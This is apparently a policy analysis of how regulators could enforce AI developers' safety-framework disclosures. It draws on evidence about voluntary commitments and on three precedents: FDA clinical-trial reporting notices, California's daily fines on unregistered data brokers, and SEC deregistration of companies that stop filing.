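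The companies did best on promises that suited them commercially. All 16 described their models' capabilities, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. The paper gives the average for that commitment as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another, but only 17 percent fits the scores it reports for individual companies.

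A score of zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Companies have good reason to keep some security measures secret, and most of the commitments did not require them to publish anything. Scores can also be too high. Companies did very well on labelling AI-generated images and audio, partly because half of them made no models that generate them and got the points automatically.

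Stelling and colleagues, working at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored each company's framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave a reason for each score. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

Aviation had decades to develop its standards, so it is fairer to judge an AI company's score against what other AI companies have already promised. A company that matched the best commitment in the 12 frameworks on every point would score 54 percent, three times the median.

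These scores measure only what companies wrote. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues that outsiders often can't tell whether a company follows its framework, and proposes that independent reviewers check. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already promised to commission such reviews.

### Is publicity enough?

Supporters of publicity argue that AI companies care about their reputation with customers, recruits and regulators, so a public score gives them a reason to improve. Wang and colleagues found some support for this. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes advice on keeping such commitments, averaged 74.4 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7 percent. But the members are among the richest and most closely watched AI companies, and might have scored well without the forum or the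 commitments.

The evidence on missing documents is less encouraging. Twelve companies had published a safety framework by May 2025, three months after the Seoul deadline, and Stelling and colleagues still counted 12 in December. If bad publicity were enough to make the remaining companies publish, at least a few should have done so in those seven months. Publicity probably has little effect on companies that few people are watching.

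Outdated and weakened documents are even harder to expose. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had made their commitments weaker or less specific without clearly explaining why. Without a log of changes, readers can't easily tell whether a company has made a sensible correction or weakened its commitment. Wang and colleagues report that companies often remove old documents from their websites or put important ones several layers deep. A watchdog such as the Midas Project can embarrass a company for breaking a precise promise, but many of the frameworks use vague phrases like "as appropriate" even for important decisions such as whether to pause development.

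A company that publicly promises a safeguard and doesn't use it may be investigated even if the promise was voluntary, because American consumer protection law bans deceptive business practices. According to AI Central, the Federal Trade Commission disclosed the day after the accord that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over how they disclose incidents and contain their models. The accord gives the commission little new information, since companies don't have to publish what their auditors find.

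There is still a good case for starting without fines. Wang and colleagues note that voluntary schemes let companies try different methods, aim for more than avoiding legal trouble and follow one approach across several countries. Legislators also drew on the frameworks that companies published voluntarily. California made such frameworks a legal duty, and the EU put them into its Code of Practice. If legislators had set fines in 2023, they would have had to guess what a good framework should contain.

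That argument gets weaker once companies know what they are supposed to publish. Eight Seoul signatories missed a deadline they had accepted, for a type of document that 12 companies had shown they could write. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments include a date for reporting back, such as six months after signing. This would cost governments almost nothing, and journalists could name the late companies as soon as the date passed. If some still hadn't reported a few months later, legislators would have much better grounds for adding a fine.

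## What older registries show about warnings, daily fines and deregistration

The AI disclosure laws are too new for anyone to know which enforcement tools work, but three older American registries have track records, each with a different tool. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns researchers and companies that fail to publish clinical trial results. California's privacy regulator fines data brokers $200 for each day they are unregistered. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, can cancel the registration of companies that stop publishing their accounts.

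In all of these cases, officials chose which companies to warn or fine rather than running an experiment, so it is often hard to tell what those companies would have done if left alone.

### Warnings: the clinical trials registry

The US government runs ClinicalTrials.gov, a public website where researchers register trials and post results. Under a 2007 law, a trial's sponsor (the company or person in charge of it) generally has to post results within a year of the last participant's final check for the main outcome. Sponsors have a motive to withhold bad results. When FDA (2026) announced reminders in April, Commissioner Marty Makary accused companies of hiding unfavorable results from patients and scientists. An AI developer whose model has failed a safety test has much the same motive to leave that result out of its filing.

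Officials took until 2017 to bring in a rule that settled which trials the law covers, and the first results under it came due in January 2018. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, measured how many sponsors obeyed. They applied the rule's criteria to all 316,342 trials in a copy of the registry from September 16, 2019. They excluded trials that the rule didn't cover, trials whose results weren't yet due, trials with too little data to tell whether results were due, and 666 trials with official permission to delay. That left 4,209 trials that should have had results.

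Sponsors had reported on time for 1,722 of these trials, or 40.9 percent. Counting late reports, 63.8 percent had results, and the other 1,523 had none. The on-time share had been flat since July 2018, so sponsors weren't getting used to the rule. US government agencies had the lowest on-time share, at 31.4 percent.

After adjusting for other factors, the odds of reporting on time were nearly 12 times as high for the most experienced sponsors, those with the most registered trials, as for the least experienced. For example, if the least experienced sponsors reported 20 percent of their trials on time (odds of 1 to 4), odds 12 times as high would mean 75 percent (3 to 1).

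Companies were also more likely than universities and other non-government sponsors to meet the deadline. But once a trial was overdue, companies were more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported. DeVito and colleagues don't explain this. It may be that universities mostly miss deadlines because they are disorganized, while companies that miss them have more often chosen not to publish.

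#### Two letters and a fine that never comes

FDA has a pyramid of sanctions much like the one Ayres and Braithwaite recommend. It first sends the sponsor a preliminary notice, which gives the sponsor 30 days to fix the problem. If the results are still missing, FDA can issue a notice of noncompliance, a public finding that the sponsor has broken the law, and the sponsor gets another 30 days.

FDA can then impose a fine. According to McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*, the law allows up to $10,000 for all violations in a single proceeding, plus up to $10,000 for each day the breach continues beyond the 30 days. Inflation adjustments have raised the daily maximum to $15,107, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors Regarding Unpublished Clinical Trial* (2026).

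As of April 2026, the FDA had never collected such a fine, according to TechTarget's *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results*. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have brought in more than $4 billion by September 2019. When they asked about enforcement in 2018, an FDA analyst replied that the agency wanted voluntary compliance and would focus on riskier trials and repeat offenders.

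Preliminary notices were rare too. Ramachandran, Morten and Ross (2021), in *Strengthening the FDA’s Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements*, used a public records request to get all 58 that FDA sent between 2013 and April 2021. Of these, 57 were about missing results, when almost 3,000 trials were overdue. No federal agency received one, although government sponsors had the worst record.

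FDA has since sped up somewhat. By late April 2026 it had sent 232 preliminary notices and eight public ones, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. It has averaged about 35 preliminary notices a year since 2021. At that rate FDA would need more than 80 years to send a notice for each of the 3,000 trials in its April announcement, although a single letter can cover several trials.

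The gaps between letters are also long. These are the dates for seven of the eight public notices, from FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* and FDA's *Pre-Notices for Potential Noncompliance*:

| Recipient | Preliminary notice | Public notice | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleron Pharma | July 2020 | April 2021 | 9 months |
| Accuitis | October 2020 | July 2021 | 9 months |
| Andrey Petrikovets | July 2020 | August 2021 | 13 months |
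| Ocugen | July 2021 | April 2022 | 9 months |
| Light Sciences Oncology | February 2022 | July 2023 | 17 months |
| FADOI Foundation | September 2023 | December 2024 | 15 months |
| Mezzion Pharma | December 2023 | January 2026 | 25 months |

The preliminary notice sets a 30-day deadline, but a sponsor that ignored it could expect at least another eight months before FDA acted. The sponsor would owe no fine for those months, because daily fines can start only after the public notice. FDA sent at least two more public notices in October 2026, to the drug companies Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). Duchesnay's preliminary notice, which FDA has published, concerned a trial of a nausea drug in pregnant adolescents.

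#### Did the letters work?

Ramachandran and colleagues found that more than 90 percent of the 57 sponsors who got a letter had posted their missing results by August 2021. Those who posted after the letter arrived took a median of about three weeks.

The letters probably caused much of the reporting. There was no comparison group, and some recipients would eventually have reported anyway. But these sponsors had already missed a legal deadline, often by a long time, and it is unlikely that so many of them were about to report in the month the letter came.

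It is less clear why they did. The letters warned of fines and even criminal prosecution, which may have frightened recipients. Recipients may also have forgotten about the trial, in which case a polite reminder would have worked just as well. Publicity can't be the main explanation, because at that time the FDA sent preliminary notices only to the sponsors and didn't publish them.

The public notices probably had some effect beyond that of the private letters. The first three recipients had ignored a private letter for nine to 13 months, and all three posted their results within a month of the public notice. By July 2023, four of the first five recipients had addressed the problem, according to Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. These numbers are tiny, and a public notice also brings the fine closer, so publicity may not be the only reason they complied.

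Acceleron and Ocugen both submitted their data within the 30 days, though Ocugen had more reason to withhold its results because its trial of an eye drug had missed its main goals. Acceleron had already published its results behind a paywall in 2019 and only had to enter them on the government's website.

The letters had much less effect on sponsors who didn't receive one. In September 2019, 36 percent of due trials had no results. Ramachandran and colleagues put the figure at more than 30 percent in early 2021, and a 2026 FDA analysis put it at 29.6 percent. The three counts use somewhat different definitions, and the share without any results also tends to fall as a registry ages, because sponsors of old trials have had longer to report late. The on-time reporting rate is a better measure of whether sponsors fear the deadline, and it was still only about 40 percent in 2021.

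That is roughly what we would expect if deterrence depends on both the size of a fine and the chance of receiving it, because sponsors who haven't received a letter can see that FDA sends letters to almost no one and fines no one. The large daily fine seems to have had little effect on these sponsors.

Critics of FDA have asked it to send more notices and start imposing fines. In 2023 the advocacy group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM) petitioned for at least 250 preliminary notices a year, according to FDA's reply (FDA 2024). Even at 250 a year, FDA would need 12 years to cover 3,000 trials. FDA agreed to make the notices public but refused to commit to fines, citing its discretion, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

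On March 30, 2026, FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, nearly ten times as many as have received its preliminary notices since 2013. The reminders come before the formal process and ask for voluntary compliance, so the response to them could help explain why letters work. If recipients respond at nearly the rate they did to the preliminary notices, a reminder is probably most of what sponsors need. FDA could learn more by sending its next batch of formal notices in random order and comparing sponsors who got theirs early with those still waiting. It can't write to everyone at once, so randomizing the order would add almost no work.

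Outside pressure without legal power has had weaker results. UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026) reports that after the group contacted 39 sponsors with poor records, their compliance rose by an average of 2.17 percent between December 2025 and March 2026. Some sponsors improved noticeably while others got worse. This result can't be compared directly with the 90 percent for FDA's letters, because UAEM looked at all of a sponsor's trials and the letters usually concerned one or two. It is still discouraging for anyone who hopes watchdogs can keep filings current by themselves.

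The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, can also withhold grants from those who don't report. Losing grants might have hurt universities more than a fine. Ramachandran and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the NIH had historically declined to take any enforcement action on its own. It has since sent more than 300 letters about potential breaches to institutions it funds, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*.

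#### What carries over to AI filings

The FDA's main difficulty is the number of trials, a problem AI regulators mostly don't have. New York's office could write to every large frontier developer in one afternoon and telephone those that didn't answer. These developers also resemble the experienced trial sponsors, which have staff to meet such deadlines. A letter about a missing form should therefore work at least as well on OpenAI or Google as it did on a small drug company.

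Outdated safety filings are harder to detect than missing trial results. A clinical trial has a completion date, so a computer can work out when its results are due. DeVito and colleagues point out that the law also holds sponsors to the dates they enter, even if these are wrong or out of date, which gives sponsors a reason to correct them. There is no public record of when an AI developer changes its safety tests, so a computer can't work out when its filing needs an update.

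The study also measured whether sponsors posted results, but not how good those results were. Earlier research found that results on ClinicalTrials.gov were generally of high quality, probably partly because they follow a standard format and registry staff check them. AI safety frameworks have no standard format, and a developer could easily respond to a warning letter with a new but vague document.

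It will also be difficult to learn much from AI enforcement itself, because there are so few large developers. If six companies receive letters and five update their filings, nobody will be able to tell how many of the five did so because of the letters.

### Daily fines: California's data broker registry

A data broker collects and sells personal information about people who aren't its customers. California's 2023 Delete Act requires brokers to register with the state's privacy agency, CalPrivacy, by January 31 each year. A broker that misses the deadline owes $200 a day, according to Paul, Weiss (2026). In November 2025 the agency set up a team to find brokers that hadn't registered.

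A broker that registers pays a yearly fee, which CalPrivacy's board recently voted to raise from $6,000 to $9,500, according to Rutan & Tucker's *California Data Broker Developments* (2026). Since August 2026 brokers have also had to collect deletion requests from a state website where Californians can ask every registered broker to erase their data. A broker may stay off the register in the hope of avoiding that work and keeping the data.

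Three decisions about 2025 registrations show how the agency counts:

| Company | Days unregistered | Fine at $200 a day | Sum paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P Global | 313 | $62,600 | $62,600 |
| ROR Partners | 250 | $50,000 | $56,600, including the registration fee |
| Datamasters | 225 | $45,000 | $45,000 |

S&P Global, the financial data company, had thought it was registered, and it registered promptly when CalPrivacy contacted it after 313 days. According to JD Supra's *CalPrivacy's Latest Data Broker Crackdown* (2026), the agency still charged it for every day of what the article calls an administrative oversight. S&P Global also had to adopt written procedures for registering on time, improve its internal checks for missing registrations, and tell its directors and staff about their duties under the order.

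ROR Partners, a marketing agency, was not registered as a data broker from February 1 to October 8, 2025. ComplianceHub.Wiki's *CalPrivacy's Data Broker Enforcement Surge* reports that it had to pay $56,600, made up of $50,000 for the 250 days and $6,600 for that year's registration fee. Including the fee meant that the company saved nothing by failing to register. ROR sold personal information only as part of its marketing services, but CalPrivacy did not accept this as an excuse, writing that "[a] sale is a sale", as Mondaq's *California Data Broker Registration Is Not Optional* reports.

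Datamasters, which sold lists of people with particular health conditions, settled for $45,000. PPC Land's *California data broker fined $45,000 for selling health condition lists* counts about 224 days between February 1 and September 13, 2025, and concludes that the settlement was close to the maximum for failing to register. Counting both the first and last day gives 225 days, which at $200 a day comes to exactly $45,000, so the settlement seems to have included no discount.

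In August 2026 Cybba, a digital marketing company, agreed to pay $52,400 and became the fourteenth broker penalized for failing to register, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California’s DROP Era Enforcement Begins* (2026). In September CalPrivacy (2026) announced a $36,400 fine for SalesIntel Research, which sells business contacts. If these sums consist only of the daily fine, they cover 262 and 182 days.

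LocateSmarter paid much more because it had also broken rules on letting consumers opt out. Frankfurt Kurnit gives the penalty as $110,490, and Rutan & Tucker gives it as $116,490. The $6,000 difference equals the old registration fee, so the higher figure may include that fee.

#### A small fine that the agency actually collects

FDA's maximum daily fine is about 75 times as large as California's, but FDA can impose it only after two letters and a long wait, and has never done so. California's fine starts the day after the deadline, with no cure period, and at least 15 brokers had paid or agreed to pay a penalty by September 2026.

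The fine is a fixed amount per day, so a company's lawyer can calculate it by counting the days. This probably makes settlements quick, since there is little to argue about once the company accepts that it is a data broker. The daily rate is also the same whatever the reason for the violation. S&P Global made an honest mistake and corrected it at once, but paid the same rate that a company in hiding would have paid. Supporters of responsive regulation would object that a company gains nothing by cooperating except fewer days of fines.

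The decisions show that CalPrivacy can find unregistered brokers and make them pay, but not that the daily rate made anyone register sooner. S&P Global went 313 days without registering, then registered promptly once the agency contacted it. The contact corrected the filing, and the fine punished a delay that had already ended. A daily fine can't prompt a company to register if the company doesn't know it is breaking the law.

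The fines could still prompt other companies that read about them to check their own registrations. Testing this would require comparing the number of registered brokers before and after the special team began work, preferably alongside figures from a state with its own broker register, such as Vermont or Texas. Even then, a rise in 2026 might have other causes, because the deletion website got a lot of attention that year and would have reminded brokers of the law. The website also gave some brokers a new reason not to register, because of the work it involves.

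In September 2026 the agency turned from missing entries to incorrect ones. CalPrivacy's *Enforcement Advisory Targets Incorrect Information in Data Broker Registration* (2026) warned brokers that they owe a fine for each day that incorrect information appears in the registry, and said the agency had already brought several cases over reporting errors. A broker whose entry was wrong from February 1 to the end of the year would owe $66,800. The warning is mainly about mistakes in the yearly registration, but read literally, it also covers an entry that was right in January and wrong by June.

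This is the closest precedent for New York's fine of $1,000 a day, which also seems to cover disclosure statements that have gone out of date. It suggests that a regulator can fine errors daily without endless disputes, at least when the entry consists of simple facts, such as an AI developer's address and owners. Whether a developer's safety framework still describes its practice is a matter of judgment, and officials would struggle to name the day it stopped doing so.

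Leading AI developers are easier to identify than most data brokers. Most brokers are obscure, and many don't think of themselves as brokers, so CalPrivacy has to look for them. But a regulator can still miss a well-known company's absence unless somebody regularly compares the register with a list of the companies that ought to be on it. S&P Global was missing from the data broker register for most of a year before CalPrivacy contacted it.

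Flat fines have less effect on AI developers because they are wealthy. S&P Global has annual revenue of more than $14 billion, so a $62,600 fine can't have mattered to it. The orders to change its procedures were probably more useful and are worth copying in AI cases. For example, a developer that has let its registration lapse could agree to put a named employee in charge of it, which would help next year's filing more than a slightly larger fine.

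### Deregistration: the SEC and companies that stop reporting

Companies whose shares trade publicly in the United States must generally file audited accounts every year and shorter reports every quarter. Section 12(j) of the Securities Exchange Act lets the SEC revoke the registration of a company's shares, or suspend it for up to 12 months, if the company breaks the act or the SEC's rules. After a revocation, brokers and dealers may no longer trade the shares. Revocation goes further than removal from a stock exchange such as Nasdaq, because shares removed from an exchange can often still trade elsewhere.

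SEC staff often begin with a letter telling a company its reports are overdue. If the company doesn't catch up, the commission can open an administrative case, in which the company has a right to notice and a hearing. Many companies never reply, and the SEC can then decide the case without them. Under a separate power in section 12(k), it can also suspend trading for up to ten business days without a hearing, and it often does this when it opens the case.

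When a company defends itself, the commissioners consider how serious and frequent its failures were, how much it was to blame, what it has done to fix them, and whether its promises for the future are believable. A company that resumes filing late in the process can therefore still lose its registration. If catching up always saved the registration, a company could ignore every letter until it was about to lose the case.

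The SEC uses this power fairly routinely. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, it brought 84 actions against companies with overdue filings, out of 456 enforcement actions in total, according to Meharban, Esmaili and Cohen (2026). It brought 121 such actions in fiscal 2023 and 59 in fiscal 2024. Not every action ends in a revocation, but the SEC started about ten times as many of these cases in one year as the FDA issued public notices in five years.

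#### Who loses when trading ends

Deregistration hurts shareholders first. They keep their shares but can't sell them through a broker, and it is hard to find a private buyer for part of a company that publishes no accounts. Most of them had no say in whether the company filed. The managers who failed to file may also own shares, but they can keep running the business and paying themselves.

The SEC answers that it also has to protect people who might buy the shares later. Without current accounts, buyers can't tell what a company is worth, and swindlers use dormant companies to sell worthless stock. Many of these companies are empty shells, so ending trade in them does limited damage. In May 2012 the SEC suspended trading in 379 dormant companies in a single day.

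It has occasionally done the same to a real business. In 2009 it revoked the registration of Nature's Sunshine Products, a Utah company that sells vitamins and herbal supplements, after the company failed to file proper reports for years. Revocation isn't necessarily permanent, because a company can file a new registration with audited accounts. Nature's Sunshine later registered again and returned to public trading.

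Revocation is a poor way to get missing documents. It usually ends the company's duty to file them, so existing shareholders may learn even less than before. The company will file only if the threat of revocation persuades it to, or if it later wants to register again badly enough to prepare new accounts.

The number of cases doesn't measure how often the threat works. A company that receives a letter and catches up never appears among the 84, so a year with few cases could mean that companies are obeying or that the SEC isn't looking. A better measure would compare the share of late companies that file within, say, three months of the first letter with the share of similar companies that file in the same period before the SEC has contacted them. An active company with thousands of shareholders would probably try hard to avoid revocation, but a dormant shell with no staff may have nobody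 left to respond to the threat.

#### Why an AI developer would be harder to remove

The SEC's threat to deregister companies is believable largely because most of the companies it removes are nearly worthless. The same threat would be less believable against a large AI developer, because so many customers depend on it. Removal would hurt those customers for the developer's failure to file, just as deregistration hurts shareholders, but there would be far more of them and they would object much more strongly.

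An AI developer that earns billions from its models has far more to lose from a week off the market than a dormant shell company does. If it believed the threat of removal, it would almost certainly update its filing.

The SEC's temporary suspension suggests a more believable threat. A regulator with the necessary power could stop a developer from signing up new customers until it corrects its filing, while existing customers keep their access. This would cost the developer money every day and be much easier to carry out than a full withdrawal. It would also leave the duty to file in place, which revocation usually doesn't.

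The SEC's rule forbids brokers to trade the shares, so it doesn't depend on the company's cooperation. New York's public list has no such effect. California's register of AI auditors comes closer, because the law that creates it bars unregistered people and firms from carrying out the AI audits it covers, according to Mondaq (2026). An auditor removed from that register could no longer do those audits, and its clients could hire another auditor without switching off a model.
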